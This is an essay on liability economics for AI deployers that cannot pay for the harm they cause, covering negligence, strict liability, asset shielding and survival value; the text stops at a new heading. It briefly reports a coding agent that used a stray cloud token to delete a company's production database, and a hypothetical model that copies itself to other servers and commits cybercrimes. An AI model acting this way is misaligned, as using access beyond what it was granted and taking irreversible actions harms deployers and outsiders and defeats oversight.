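# How the Ability to Survive Failure Affects the Risks AI Deployers Take

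## Who pays when a deployed AI system fails

AI systems can fail and do damage, and the organisations that deploy them differ enormously in how much damage they could pay for. Two firms, one with assets of $2 million and the other with $2 billion, might deploy the same AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as changing files or moving money. A failure that did $50 million of harm would cost the larger firm a fortieth of its assets. The smaller firm would lose everything and still leave $48 million unpaid. Which firm takes more risk with the agent, and does it take too much?

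One could argue that either firm will take more risk. The small one can lose at most $2 million whatever harm it does, so a catastrophe is no worse for its owners than a middling accident. But either accident would put the firm out of business and wipe out its future profits, which might make the owners more careful than a rich competitor. Judging whether a firm takes too much risk requires a standard, since it can take more risk than its competitor and still take too little. Economists who study accident law have one, and they worked most of it out decades before AI agents existed, with drivers, restaurants and nuclear plants in mind.

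### Deployers, developers and the law

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own product or operations, whether or not it built the system. The developer is the organisation that builds and supplies the AI model. The European Union's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, define a deployer as any body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal use. The Act calls the other party a "provider", meaning whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name.

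The same company can both develop and deploy an AI system. Google builds the AI that writes summaries for its own search results, and in June 2026 a German court held the company liable for those summaries. The court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries for themselves, as the security specialist Bruce Schneier recounts in *AI and Liability* (2026).

Under English law, an AI system cannot itself be liable for harm, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement published in final form in July 2026. The law firm Freshfields summarises the reasoning as follows. AI has no legal personality, so responsibility has to fall on people or companies, and existing law can generally assign it without a special regime for AI. Often a contract between the parties settles who bears a loss. Where they have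 no contract, *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, points to the tort of negligence (a tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation).

The usual rule is negligence, under which the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law required. The main alternative is strict liability, under which the injurer pays for the harm it caused, however careful it was. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as the use of explosives, as the Harvard economist Steven Shavell notes in *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey of the field. A negligence case over an AI agent would probably depend on whether the deployer took precautions like human review. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the burden of an available precaution has to be weighed against the harm an unsupervised agent could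 do at scale. It also argues that deployers can no longer call such harm unforeseeable, because published incidents already show agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions.

How often deployers will have to pay is still unsettled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to treat an agent as the instrument of the deployer that configured it and gave it credentials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents this as less certain, because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules,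 while experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents.

Even if every court agreed that deployers must pay, a deployer might not have the money.

### A debt larger than the firm

A firm is insolvent when it cannot pay what it owes. If the firm is a company, its owners usually have limited liability, which means they can lose what they invested but need not pay the firm's debts. In *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985), Easterbrook and Fischel give the example of someone who buys $100 of stock and risks only that $100. So if the $2 million firm owes $50 million, its shareholders keep their houses and savings. The victims may not even get the $2 million. Hansmann and Kraakman point out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that under American bankruptcy rules, lenders who hold security over the firm's assets come before tort victims, who share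 what is left with the firm's ordinary creditors.

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for harm that a court holds it liable for. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the term in this sense, though some lawyers reserve it for people with no assets at all. The wider sense is useful here because it depends on both how much a firm can pay and how large the harm is. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Similarly, the deployer with $2 billion can pay for a $50 million failure but is judgment-proof against a $10 billion one.

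Judgment-proofness and limited liability are easy to confuse because they often occur in the same case. Limited liability is a legal rule that protects a company's owners, whereas judgment-proofness is a shortage of money and can exist without a company. For example, a sole trader with $30,000 cannot pay a $100,000 judgment. Hansmann and Kraakman, who want to make shareholders liable for corporate torts, concede that shareholders would still pay only until they went bankrupt. Easterbrook and Fischel, who defend limited liability, make much the same point. Conversely, when a company can pay every claim, its owners never need the protection of limited liability.

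Owners' protection from their company's debts is not absolute either. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes housing AI agents in companies of their own, relies on existing doctrines that let victims recover money from the owners in some cases. The best known is "piercing the corporate veil", in which a court makes shareholders pay the company's debts. Easterbrook and Fischel describe it as rare and severe, and find that courts apply it almost exclusively to companies with a few owners who also run the business.

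Moral hazard is the weakening of care when someone else bears the loss. Insurance is the textbook cause. Another is being judgment-proof, which means having too little money to pay for the harm one causes, so that the victims bear the unpaid part. Economists can prove under fairly general assumptions that having few assets weakens care. But "judgment-proof" describes a firm's finances, while "moral hazard" describes a change in its behaviour. A well-insured firm with $2 billion can grow careless, and a judgment-proof firm can be scrupulous if its managers worry about its reputation or dislike hurting people.

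A firm may also be able to draw on money beyond its own assets. One source is insurance, and according to *Acting with AI* (2026), insurers already sell liability cover designed for AI. A firm with $2 million in assets and a $50 million policy that covers the accident is better able to pay than a firm with $20 million in assets and no policy. Limited liability means that investors do not have to put in more money after a disaster, but they may choose to if the firm's future looks worth more than its debts. A parent company or a government may also rescue the firm.

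Insurance, new capital and free rescues affect a firm's incentives differently. An insured firm pays for its risk in advance, and if the insurer can see how careful the firm is, carelessness raises the premiums it pays each year. A firm that raises new capital after an accident gives up part of its future earnings. A firm that expects a free rescue may never pay anything. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls this distortion "charity hazard" and lists it separately from judgment-proofness and the moral hazard of insurance.

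### Whose loss it is

Everything so far has treated "the harm" as one sum. It matters a good deal who suffers it.

Some losses fall on the deployer. In late April 2026, a coding agent working at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its credentials. In a file that had nothing to do with its task, the agent came across a token that gave access to PocketOS's cloud hosting, and with that token it deleted the volume where the production database was stored. Brinsa, who describes the case in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word hides how the system got the power to do damage. PocketOS was the first to suffer from the deletion, so it had a reason to protect its database even without the threat of legal liability.

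Investors and lenders agree to share in losses of this kind. Easterbrook and Fischel call lenders, suppliers, employees and customers "voluntary creditors" because they can ask for better terms when they see that a firm is risky. A lender who suspects that a startup's AI agent might wreck the business can charge more interest or write conditions into the loan. The firm then pays for its risk before anything goes wrong. Easterbrook and Fischel admit that this works less well when nobody outside the firm can tell how risky it is.

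Customers have some of the same power, depending on what they know. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates this with restaurants and food poisoning. If diners know how clean each kitchen is, they add the expected cost of falling ill to the menu price, so a dirty restaurant loses customers even if the law never makes it pay damages. If they know only how clean restaurants are on average, no single owner gains by keeping a cleaner kitchen, because diners wouldn't notice, and hygiene declines everywhere. A car rental business choosing software is probably like the second group of diners, unable to tell how safe each product is. It can ask for a warranty or a promise of compensation, but a $50 million promise from a firm with $2 million is worth about $2 million unless an insurer backs it.

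Outsiders have no chance to bargain over safety. A pedestrian hit by a taxi never agreed to a fare and could not have chosen a safer cab. Trout's AI examples include a model that reproduces a stranger's copyrighted work and, much worse, a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Trout concludes that liability and insurance can contribute most where a catastrophe would harm outsiders, because the market already partly protects customers. Trout is affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has an interest in the subject, but the underlying point about customers and strangers comes from Shavell's much older work.

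A single accident can cause all of these kinds of harm. Suppose a firm uses a developer's coding agent, and the agent puts a bug into the firm's platform, which thousands of other businesses rely on. The firm is the developer's customer, and the businesses are the firm's customers. The cost of repairs is the firm's own loss, and the people whom the businesses let down are mostly outsiders. A deployer's inability to pay matters most for these outsiders, because neither price nor contract protected them beforehand.

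### How much risk is too much

A deployer takes too much risk if it takes more than a decision-maker would take if they bore every gain and loss, including those of outsiders, and too little if it takes less. This standard uses the measure in Shavell's 1980 article, which is the benefit people get from an activity minus the losses from accidents and the cost of preventing them. The measure leaves out lawyers' fees and who gains or loses, and it counts a possible loss as its size multiplied by its probability. The best outcome by this measure can still include accidents, because some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent.

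How much risk a firm takes depends on two decisions, its care level and its activity level. The care level is how much the firm spends on making a given activity safer, for instance on people who check an AI system's output. The activity level is whether the firm does the activity at all, and how much. For a driver, the care level is how attentively they drive, and the activity level is how many miles they drive.

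In Shavell's survey, *x* is the amount spent on care each time the activity takes place, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident given that care, and *h* is the harm an accident causes. The best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*. The activity is worth repeating as long as the benefit of one more round exceeds that minimum.

Strict liability leads an injurer who can pay to choose the right levels of both care and activity, because the injurer's own costs then equal the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x)h*. Negligence also leads to the right level of care if the court sets the standard correctly, but it leads to too much activity. A careful driver, for example, owes nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, and so drives too much.

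In this example, deploying the agent that the two firms want is worth $700,000 a year before safety costs and harm, and the deployer keeps all of that value. A severe failure does $50 million of harm, all of it to outsiders. Without human checks, the probability of such a failure is 2% a year. Checks cost $300,000 a year and cut the probability to 0.5%.

| Choice | Yearly gain | Cost of checks | Expected harm | Net gain to society |
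| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do not deploy | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Deploy without checks | $700,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | −$300,000 |
| Deploy with checks | $700,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 |

Expected harm is the probability of failure times $50 million. The checks cost $300,000 a year and reduce expected harm by $750,000 a year. Society gains $150,000 a year if the agent is deployed with the checks and loses $300,000 a year if it is deployed without them.

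In this example, an owner who takes too much risk runs the agent unchecked, which leaves society $450,000 a year worse off than the best choice. That is three times the $150,000 wasted by an owner who takes too little risk and doesn't deploy the agent. Running the agent unchecked is also the harder mistake to notice, because in 98 years out of 100 the agent does no severe harm and its owner is $300,000 richer than a competitor who paid for checks.

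The ranking depends on how bad a failure would be. If the harm were below $20 million, the checks would cost more than they saved, and the best choice would be to deploy without them. If it were above $80 million, nobody should deploy the agent, even with checks. The deployer's assets don't affect the calculation, so if the harm is $50 million, deploying with checks is the right choice for both the firm with $2 million and the firm with $2 billion.

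## Why firms that cannot pay for harm take too much risk

Under strict liability, the firm with $2 billion will deploy the agent with human checks, as it should, because it would have to pay the full $50 million after a failure. The firm with $2 million will deploy it without them, because it can pay at most $2 million. Summers's *Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) was one of the first formal analyses of this problem. In 1986, Shavell published the version that economists have extended and criticized since.

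### The smaller of two sums

A firm that could pay for any accident would minimize *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, as society would want. A firm with assets *y* pays *h* after an accident if it has that much, and *y* if it doesn't. So its owners minimize *x + p(x)min(y, h)*, where min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of *y* and *h*.

Shavell starts by assuming that the injurer has no insurance and that taking care requires effort but no spending, so it doesn't use up the injurer's assets. Most of the later debate has been about the second assumption.

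The first result is that the firm takes too little care. Each extra dollar spent on care reduces the chance of an accident by less than the one before. For society, the firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly a dollar of expected harm. The owners instead stop when the last dollar saves them a dollar in expected payments, and they never pay more than the firm's assets, *y*. If those assets are a tenth of the harm, the owners stop when one more dollar would still prevent nearly ten dollars of expected harm. Firms with fewer assets stop sooner, and Shavell shows that a firm with few enough assets takes no care.

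The second result is too much activity, because the owners carry on the activity whenever its benefit exceeds *x + p(x)y*, which is less than its full cost to society. More care alone does not fix this, because victims still bear part of the remaining harm even when the firm is careful.

In the running example, the $2 million firm has a 2% chance each year of losing everything if it runs the agent unchecked, an expected cost of $40,000. Checks would reduce the chance to 0.5% and the expected cost to $10,000, saving the firm $30,000 a year, but they cost $300,000 a year. So the firm deploys the agent unchecked and expects to make $660,000 a year, compared with $390,000 if it paid for checks. Outsiders bear $960,000 a year in expected harm that nobody will pay for, so the expected net loss to society is $300,000 a year.

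The table gives what owners can expect to pay each year, for checks and damages together, at four levels of assets.

| Firm's assets | Without checks | With checks, strict liability | With checks, negligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 million | $40,000 | $310,000 | $300,000 |
| $17 million | $340,000 | $385,000 | $300,000 |
| $30 million | $600,000 | $450,000 | $300,000 |
| $2 billion | $1,000,000 | $550,000 | $300,000 |

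Under strict liability, checks save a judgment-proof firm 1.5% of its assets each year, so they pay for themselves only if the firm has more than $20 million. A firm with $19 million therefore skips the checks, as the small firm does, even though it is more than nine times as rich.

The same figures show that firms deploy too many agents. An owner will deploy any agent worth more than the owner's lowest cost of running it. The $2 million firm will therefore deploy any agent worth more than $40,000 a year, although society benefits only if the agent is worth more than $550,000. The firm with $30 million pays for checks, as it should, but it would still deploy an agent worth $460,000 a year, at a loss to society of $90,000. The small firm's realistic alternatives for the agent in the example are to run it unchecked or not to run it, and society would be better off if the firm did not run it.

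Full insurance would correct a judgment-proof firm's incentives, but the firm has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, so seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that the victim would otherwise have borne. With full cover, the $2 million firm would spend at least $550,000 a year on checks and premiums to avoid an expected loss of $40,000. Shavell proves that owners in this position never buy cover if they care only about average returns. Owners who dislike risk may buy it, but only if they have enough to lose.

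The model also leaves out the future profits that owners lose when a firm fails, which can change the answer a good deal.

### Why negligence does better

If the courts instead use negligence and treat human checks as the care that the law requires, a firm that pays for checks owes nothing when its agent fails. Under strict liability, checks only make a payment less likely. Checks therefore save a judgment-proof firm the full 2% of its assets under negligence, so they are worth buying if it has more than $15 million. The firm with $17 million uses checks under negligence but not under strict liability.

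*Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) explains this through two opposing subsidies, both of which come from victims. A firm that can't pay in full is subsidized for being careless, because victims bear part of the harm. A negligence rule subsidizes careful firms, because victims bear all of the harm from accidents that happen despite their care. The second subsidy partly offsets the first.

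A negligence rule doesn't offset this for the $2 million firm, which would still rather risk $40,000 than spend $300,000. Negligence also makes the activity problem worse. A firm that checks its agent ignores the remaining $250,000 of expected harm, so it would deploy any agent worth more than $300,000 a year, however rich it was. The advantage of negligence also depends on a court being able to establish afterwards whether the firm took proper care. If a deployer could persuade a judge that a reviewer who approved everything within two seconds was a human check, it could avoid liability while taking little care.

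### When care costs money

Driving attentively takes effort, whereas a firm that hires human reviewers spends money that victims could otherwise claim after an accident. T. R. Beard pointed out in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990) that paying for care out of these funds can reverse Shavell's first result.

*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) compares the two models. If a firm spends a dollar on safety and then has an accident that ruins it, the dollar has cost the owners nothing, because the victims would have taken it anyway. A dollar of care therefore costs the owners only 1 − *p* dollars, where *p* is the probability of an accident, and victims in effect pay the rest. If this discount outweighs the owners' limited stake in avoiding harm, the firm spends more on care than society would want.

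In the running example, the discount is tiny. Paying $300,000 for checks leaves the small firm with $1.7 million to lose instead of $2 million. The chance of losing that money is 0.5%, so the discount is worth 0.5% of $300,000, or $1,500. It lowers the level of assets at which checks pay for themselves from $20 million to $19.9 million.

Whether a firm spends too much on care also depends on how likely harm is. In Miceli and Segerson's model, a judgment-proof firm overspends only if its assets after paying for care exceed (1 − *p*)*h*, where *p* is the probability of harm and *h* is its size. Suppose a deployer could vary its care smoothly, and the best level of care left a 0.5% chance of a $50 million failure. The firm would overspend only if it had roughly between $49.75 million and $50 million left after paying for care. If the chance were 30%, overspending would begin at $35 million.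 This supports Shavell's reply, in a footnote to *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), that the effect matters less when harm is less likely.

*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) describes a different problem for very poor firms. If care costs money, a firm can't take more of it than it can afford. A deployer with $200,000 cannot buy $300,000 worth of checks, however much of the cost would fall on future victims through reduced compensation. So firms with few assets may take even less care than Shavell's model predicts.

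A second reply, from van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, is that owners who expect to lose spare cash in a bankruptcy will pay it out to themselves first. Each dollar spent on safety then reduces dividends by a dollar, so the owners bear its full cost. They say Beard's result "relies on an implicit assumption" that judgment-proof firms irrationally hold on to their profits. The result also requires owners to fix their spending on care for a period. The more often they reconsider that spending, the closer the discount on care gets to zero. An AI deployer can change the number of people who review an agent's work from one week to the next.

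The point about dividends seems less damaging for young firms, because a startup that keeps a year's salaries in the bank needs that cash to operate.

 van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, go on to ask how much any of this matters in practice. They find that excessive care requires quite specific assumptions and that, even when these hold, the excess is probably small. For rare and very large failures, then, Beard's effect is a small correction to Shavell's result.

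Researchers also disagree about which liability rule works better when care costs money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, agrees that negligence produces more care when care takes only effort, but argues that strict liability produces more when care costs money. The two rules differ in how likely the injurer is to pay damages, and MacMinn finds that this difference is enough to reverse the ranking, both for companies and for individuals who dislike risk. Miceli and Segerson find instead that, even when care costs money, negligence leads to the right level of care over a wider range of injurers' assets than strict liability does.

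The disagreement may be partly about the difference between more care and better care. In Miceli and Segerson's model too, firms with almost enough assets to pay in full take more care under strict liability, but the extra care is the wasteful kind that Beard described. Negligence still does better in the running example, since checks pay for themselves when a firm has more than $15 million in assets under negligence, compared with $19.9 million under strict liability.

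### Fewer accidents or smaller ones

In the models discussed so far, care makes accidents less likely but doesn't change how much harm they do. Requiring human approval for an agent's actions works roughly this way. Other precautions limit the damage when an accident happens, such as a cap on how much money an agent can move or credentials that open only one database. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that firms that can't pay for harm treat these two kinds of precaution very differently.

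Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of causing harm of 120. It expects to pay 10, because it can't pay more than its assets. If it doubles the chance of an accident by cutting back on care, it expects to pay 20, so it bears most of the increase in expected harm. If it instead doubles the size of the harm to 240, it still expects to pay 10, and the victims bear the whole increase.

A judgment-proof firm therefore has no reason to spend anything on limiting damage, unless it limits the damage so far that it could pay for what remains. It takes either the right amount of this kind of care or none. For example, a deployer without human checks might be able to buy a spending limit for its agent that costs $100,000 a year and cuts the harm from a failure from $50 million to $10 million. With a 2% chance of failure each year, the limit would prevent $800,000 a year in expected harm.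 A firm with $12 million could pay for the smaller accident in full, but it would still turn the limit down, because it expects to pay $300,000 a year with the limit, including its price, and $240,000 without it. Under strict liability, the limit is worth buying only for firms with at least $15 million. Under negligence, if the courts required the limit, it would be worth buying for firms with at least $5 million.

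Under Beard's discount, spending on damage limitation costs the owners slightly less than its face value. The discount can't produce excessive care here, because that spending saves an insolvent firm nothing.

A firm that can both prevent accidents and limit their damage may also choose the wrong mix of precautions. It may spend nothing on limiting damage and then, because any accident would now ruin it, spend too much on preventing accidents. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest are writing about activities such as shipping, where radar prevents collisions and lifeboats save people after one. An AI deployer would make the same mistake if it had a diligent team of reviewers but gave its agent access to everything. The excessive care is hardly reassuring, since it results from neglecting the other precaution. It doesn't depend on Beard's discount, and it can arise even in a firm that could have paid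 for the accident had it taken the right precautions.

### Firms that make themselves unable to pay

Owners can choose how much of a firm's assets to leave within reach of victims, though the analysis so far has treated those assets as fixed. In the running example, the $2 billion firm makes $150,000 a year from its agent if it pays for checks and for all expected harm. If it moved the agent into a subsidiary with assets of $2 million, and courts respected the separation, it could run the agent unchecked and make $660,000 a year. The restructuring would earn it an extra $510,000 a year without making anything safer or more useful.

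Competition also favors firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause. Before counting the gain from the agent, a firm that can pay in full has yearly costs of $550,000, while the $2 million firm has costs of $40,000, so the small firm can charge customers much less. In the model of van 't Veld and colleagues, if neither production nor safety gets cheaper with size, imposing liability on a hazardous industry leaves only the smallest firms in business, none of which can pay for a large accident. The assumption about size may well be wrong for AI, since one team of reviewers or one monitoring system might serve many agents.

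Firms have several ways of putting assets beyond the reach of people they harm. Before the United States tightened liability for oil spills in 1990, some shippers prepared to split their fleets into companies that owned one ship each. A Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and so carry the liability, for ten cents a barrel. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes how New York taxi owners used both separate companies and debt. Large fleets were divided into companies with two or three cabs each. The valuable asset was the medallion, a licence to operate a cab, then worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed so heavily against their medallions that victims found little left to claim. A jury awarded one disabled victim $3.2 million, but he settled for $132,000.

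Secured lenders collect before accident victims, so a firm can shield its assets by borrowing against them. But the owners then have to take the borrowed cash out of the company, through dividends or salaries, or the victims could claim that instead. A firm without physical assets can borrow against future income, as David Bowie did with the royalties from his old albums. A software company with steady subscriptions might do the same.

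Che and Spier illustrate the incentives with a small taxi business. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and will earn $200 from the cab. An accident would do $1,000 of harm. Driving carefully takes effort worth $18 and cuts the probability of an accident from 20% to 10%. Care is worthwhile for society because it prevents $100 of expected harm. But the entrepreneur will drive carefully only if a tenth of what they stand to lose in an accident exceeds $18.

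| Arrangement | Owner's stake | Saving from care | Careful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borrow $300; lender collects before victims | $200 | $20.00 | Yes |
| Borrow $500 and take out the spare cash; lender collects before victims | $0 | $0 | No |
| Victims collect before the lender | $167 | $16.70 | No |
| Lender must pay whatever harm the firm can't | $111 | $11.10 | No |
| Lender collects first, but only up to $300 | $200 | $20.00 | Yes |

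In the first row, the owner has reason to be careful even though the lender is repaid before any victims. A lender who is sure of repayment charges no extra interest, which leaves the owner with more to lose. Owners become careless when they borrow more than the business needs, as in the second row, where the owner has nothing at stake.

Both obvious remedies stop the excessive borrowing but fail because they shrink the owner's stake. If victims collect first, the lender faces a risk and raises the interest rate, so the owner's stake falls to $167. If the lender must pay for unpaid harm, the rate rises further and the stake falls to $111. Che and Spier prefer the rule in the last row, under which lenders collect before victims up to a fixed limit and after them on any debt above it. The owner then gains nothing by borrowing more than $300.

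That rule requires someone to decide how much borrowing a business needs. Che and Spier's 2005 draft of *Strategic Judgment Proofing* argues that a reasonable estimate would be enough, as long as the limit doesn't rise with the amount the firm actually borrows. The estimate seems easier to make for a taxi company, whose taxis have a market price, than for a software company.

The draft also considers two remedies that act on the firm more directly, compulsory insurance and higher damages. Compulsory insurance gives the owner even less reason to take care if the insurer can't observe how careful the firm is. Higher damages can also backfire. In a version of the taxi example where the harm is either $10 or $1,000, tripling the damages raises what the firm pays after a small accident, but it can't raise what a bankrupt firm pays after a large one. The owner therefore gains less by avoiding the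 large accident, and the saving from care drops from $19 to $17, below the $18 that care costs.

These results depend heavily on what outsiders can see. Che and Spier assume that the lender can't observe the owner's care. If the lender could observe it accurately, making the lender liable would give the best possible result, because the lender would require proper care as a condition of the loan. For AI deployers, the effect of liability therefore depends largely on whether a bank, or anyone else with money at stake, can tell a carefully supervised AI agent from a neglected one.

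### Agents with disposable identities

Someone who runs an AI agent may not have to put their name in a register, while a company that splits itself into subsidiaries still does. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies markets in which agents sell services under identities that are easy to abandon and replace. One example is ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain. It gives each agent an identifier and a public record of customers' feedback, but doesn't tie the agent to a verified person or company.

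In one model, an agent builds up a reputation, which brings it more business. In each period, its controller can either provide an honest service for a fee or steal some of the money customers have entrusted to the agent and start again with a damaged reputation or a new identity. Suppose an agent handles $100,000 for a 2% fee and its controller could steal half. Honest service earns $2,000 before costs, and theft earns $50,000. The controller therefore gains from theft unless starting again, including the business lost in the meantime, costs more than the $48,000 difference. A good reputation gives the controller more future income to lose, which discourages theft, but also more customer money to steal, which encourages it.

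Gatta and colleagues describe deliberate theft, whereas Shavell's firms are careless, but the same worry applies to carelessness. A controller who can abandon an identity after a theft can also abandon it after an accident, and so has less reason to prevent accidents.

A controller who can't be found differs from one who is judgment-proof, because the first may have plenty of money. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest separate these cases, which they say Summers and Shavell conflated. If courts catch one careless injurer in four, they can restore the incentive for care by charging that injurer four times the harm. This doesn't work if the injurer can't pay for the harm even once, or if nobody ever traces the controller.

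*How to Count AIs* proposes registering each agent as a company, which would give victims somebody to sue. But if the company had no money, they would be no better off than the victims of the $2 million firm. Gatta and colleagues examine a different safeguard, in which the agent puts up a deposit in proportion to the business it handles and forfeits it for misconduct. In the example above, a deposit of $30,000 would cut the temptation from $48,000 to about $18,000. It would also tie up the money of honest agents, which makes honest work less profitable. But misconduct would be expensive even if victims could not find the controller, because the controller would have handed over the money before the agent started work.

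## How the fear of going out of business changes the choice

In the figures so far, the $2 million firm skips human checks because it has only $2 million to lose. A failure that bankrupts a firm also ends the business, so the owners lose its future profits as well. The firm's survival value is what those profits are worth today, beyond its present assets. A young software company may have little in the bank and still be worth a great deal to its owners, so survival value could easily matter more to them than assets do.

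If *y* is the firm's assets and *S* its survival value, a fatal accident costs the owners *y + S* instead of *y*. They therefore minimize *x + p(x)(y + S)*, the cost of care plus their expected loss. In the running example, checks now save the owners 1.5% of *y + S* a year instead of 1.5% of *y*. The checks still pay for themselves only if *y + S* exceeds $20 million, so the firm with $2 million in assets needs a survival value above $18 million.

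The table shows the yearly profit the firm's owners can expect from the agent, after the cost of checks and their own expected losses.

| Survival value | Without checks | With checks | Owners' choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $660,000 | $390,000 | Deploy unchecked |
| $20 million | $260,000 | $290,000 | Deploy with checks |
| $48 million | −$300,000 | $150,000 | Deploy with checks |
| $100 million | −$1,340,000 | −$110,000 | Do not deploy |

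If the survival value is $48 million, the owners have $50 million at stake, the same as the victims, and their expected profits equal the net gain to society. Any survival value between $18 million and $78 million is enough to lead them to deploy the agent with checks, which is the best choice for society. Above $78 million they won't deploy it at all, and society loses the $150,000 a year that an agent with checks would have provided.

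### When caution goes too far

The owners' figures depend on what a failure costs them, so the amount of harm to other people doesn't affect those figures as long as it is enough to ruin the firm. Suppose a failure did only $5 million of harm but still put the firm out of business, ending $100 million in future profits. Running the agent unchecked would then be the best choice for society, worth $600,000 a year, compared with $375,000 if the firm paid for checks. But an accident would cost the owners $102 million, about twenty times what it would cost the victims. The owners would still expect to lose $1.34 million a year without checks and $110,000 with them, so they would refuse to deploy the agent.

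A $5 million bill probably would not put a firm out of business if it expected to earn $100 million. The firm is only $3 million short, and an investor who believed in the $100 million would put that up for a small share of the business. The owners would then lose $5 million in total, the same amount as the harm, so they would run the agent unchecked, as society would want. Gilpatric and Butler's model in *Debt Matters* allows for this. Owners of a firm in financial trouble pay to restructure its debts if that costs less than the future profits they would otherwise lose.

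So excessive caution requires something that stops the company from raising new money. Investors may not be able to tell whether it can still expect future profits, or the accident may have destroyed those profits. Gilpatric and Butler mention travellers who avoid booking with a struggling airline and suppliers who start to demand cash in advance. A company that sells the services of an AI agent could easily have similar trouble just after the agent did $5 million of damage.

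The owners may lose the profits for good without society losing them. If customers move to a rival that serves them equally well, the rival's owners gain roughly what the first firm's owners lost. To the extent that rivals don't take over the business, society loses the profits too, and the owners are right to count that loss.

In the $5 million example, the right choice depends heavily on what share of the lost profits rivals would take over. If the share is more than 85%, the firm should run the agent unchecked. If it is between 25% and 85%, the firm should deploy the agent with checks. Below 25%, the firm's refusal to deploy is correct. Gilpatric and Butler treat a firm's value to its owners and creditors as its full social value, which in effect assumes that rivals replace nothing. That seems too pessimistic for most software, since customers can usually find another supplier.

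### Running out of cash

A firm can also go out of business because it runs out of money, and spending on safety makes that more likely. Evans and Gilpatric (2017), in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress*, model a firm that faces both dangers. They treat a takeover by creditors the same as closure, because the original owners lose the future profits either way.

In their model, as Trout explains, the firm's level of care depends on whether liability or poor profits are more likely to put it out of business. If liability is the greater danger, the firm takes more care than its assets alone would justify. It may even take more than a firm that could pay for any accident would take under strict liability. If poor profits are the greater danger, the firm takes even less care than the basic model of a judgment-proof firm predicts, which is already too little.

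Suppose the $2 million firm has a survival value of $20 million. Checks reduce its owners' expected loss by 1.5% of $22 million, or $330,000 a year, which is more than the $300,000 the checks cost. But $300,000 is 15% of the firm's assets. If paying it adds two percentage points to the chance that the firm runs out of cash, the owners' expected loss rises by 2% of the survival value, or $400,000. The checks then effectively cost the owners $700,000 a year and save them only $330,000, so they run the agent without checks.

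The checks cut the chance of a fatal accident by 1.5 percentage points but raise the chance of running out of cash by two points, so on balance they make the firm more likely to fail. A more valuable future would therefore give the owners a stronger reason to skip them. If the checks raised the chance of running out of cash by only half a point, the firm would buy them once its survival value passed $27 million, compared with $18 million when cash is no problem. Survival value gives owners a reason to be careful only when being careful makes the firm more likely to survive.

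Trout thinks that poor profits are a greater danger than a catastrophic accident to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. These companies compete fiercely for customers, whereas such an accident is rare and uncertain, so the wish to survive probably makes them less careful about catastrophes. The same wish might make a deployer with steady income and few competitors more careful.

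Evans and Gilpatric find the same pattern whether care makes accidents less likely or less harmful, so survival value can also give a firm a reason to limit the damage. The firm with $12 million in assets turned down a $100,000 measure that would have limited the damage from an accident to $10 million, which it could have paid and stayed in business. If its survival value is more than $3 million, the measure is worth buying because the firm would then survive the accident. The $2 million firm gains nothing from the measure, since an accident would ruin it with or without it.

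Evans and Gilpatric built their model with pollution in mind, where the victims are outsiders and care only adds to costs. But if the likely victims are customers, a safer product may sell better, so spending on care could reduce both dangers.

They also assume that profits have a single peak, meaning that results cluster around one typical figure and become rarer further from it. They concede that this may not fit a firm launching a major product or entering a new market, which may do very well or very badly with little in between. Many startups are like this. For them, spending $300,000 on checks may hardly change the chance of survival, because a hit would easily pay for the checks and a flop would bankrupt the firm anyway. That weakens the case for saving money on safety.

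But the chance of a flop also lowers survival value. If success would be worth $20 million and has a 40% chance, the firm's survival value is $8 million, less than the $18 million needed to make checks worthwhile. Trout says that with two peaks, a firm's care level may rise and then fall as its assets grow, but still thinks the broader point about survival holds.

### Gambling near failure

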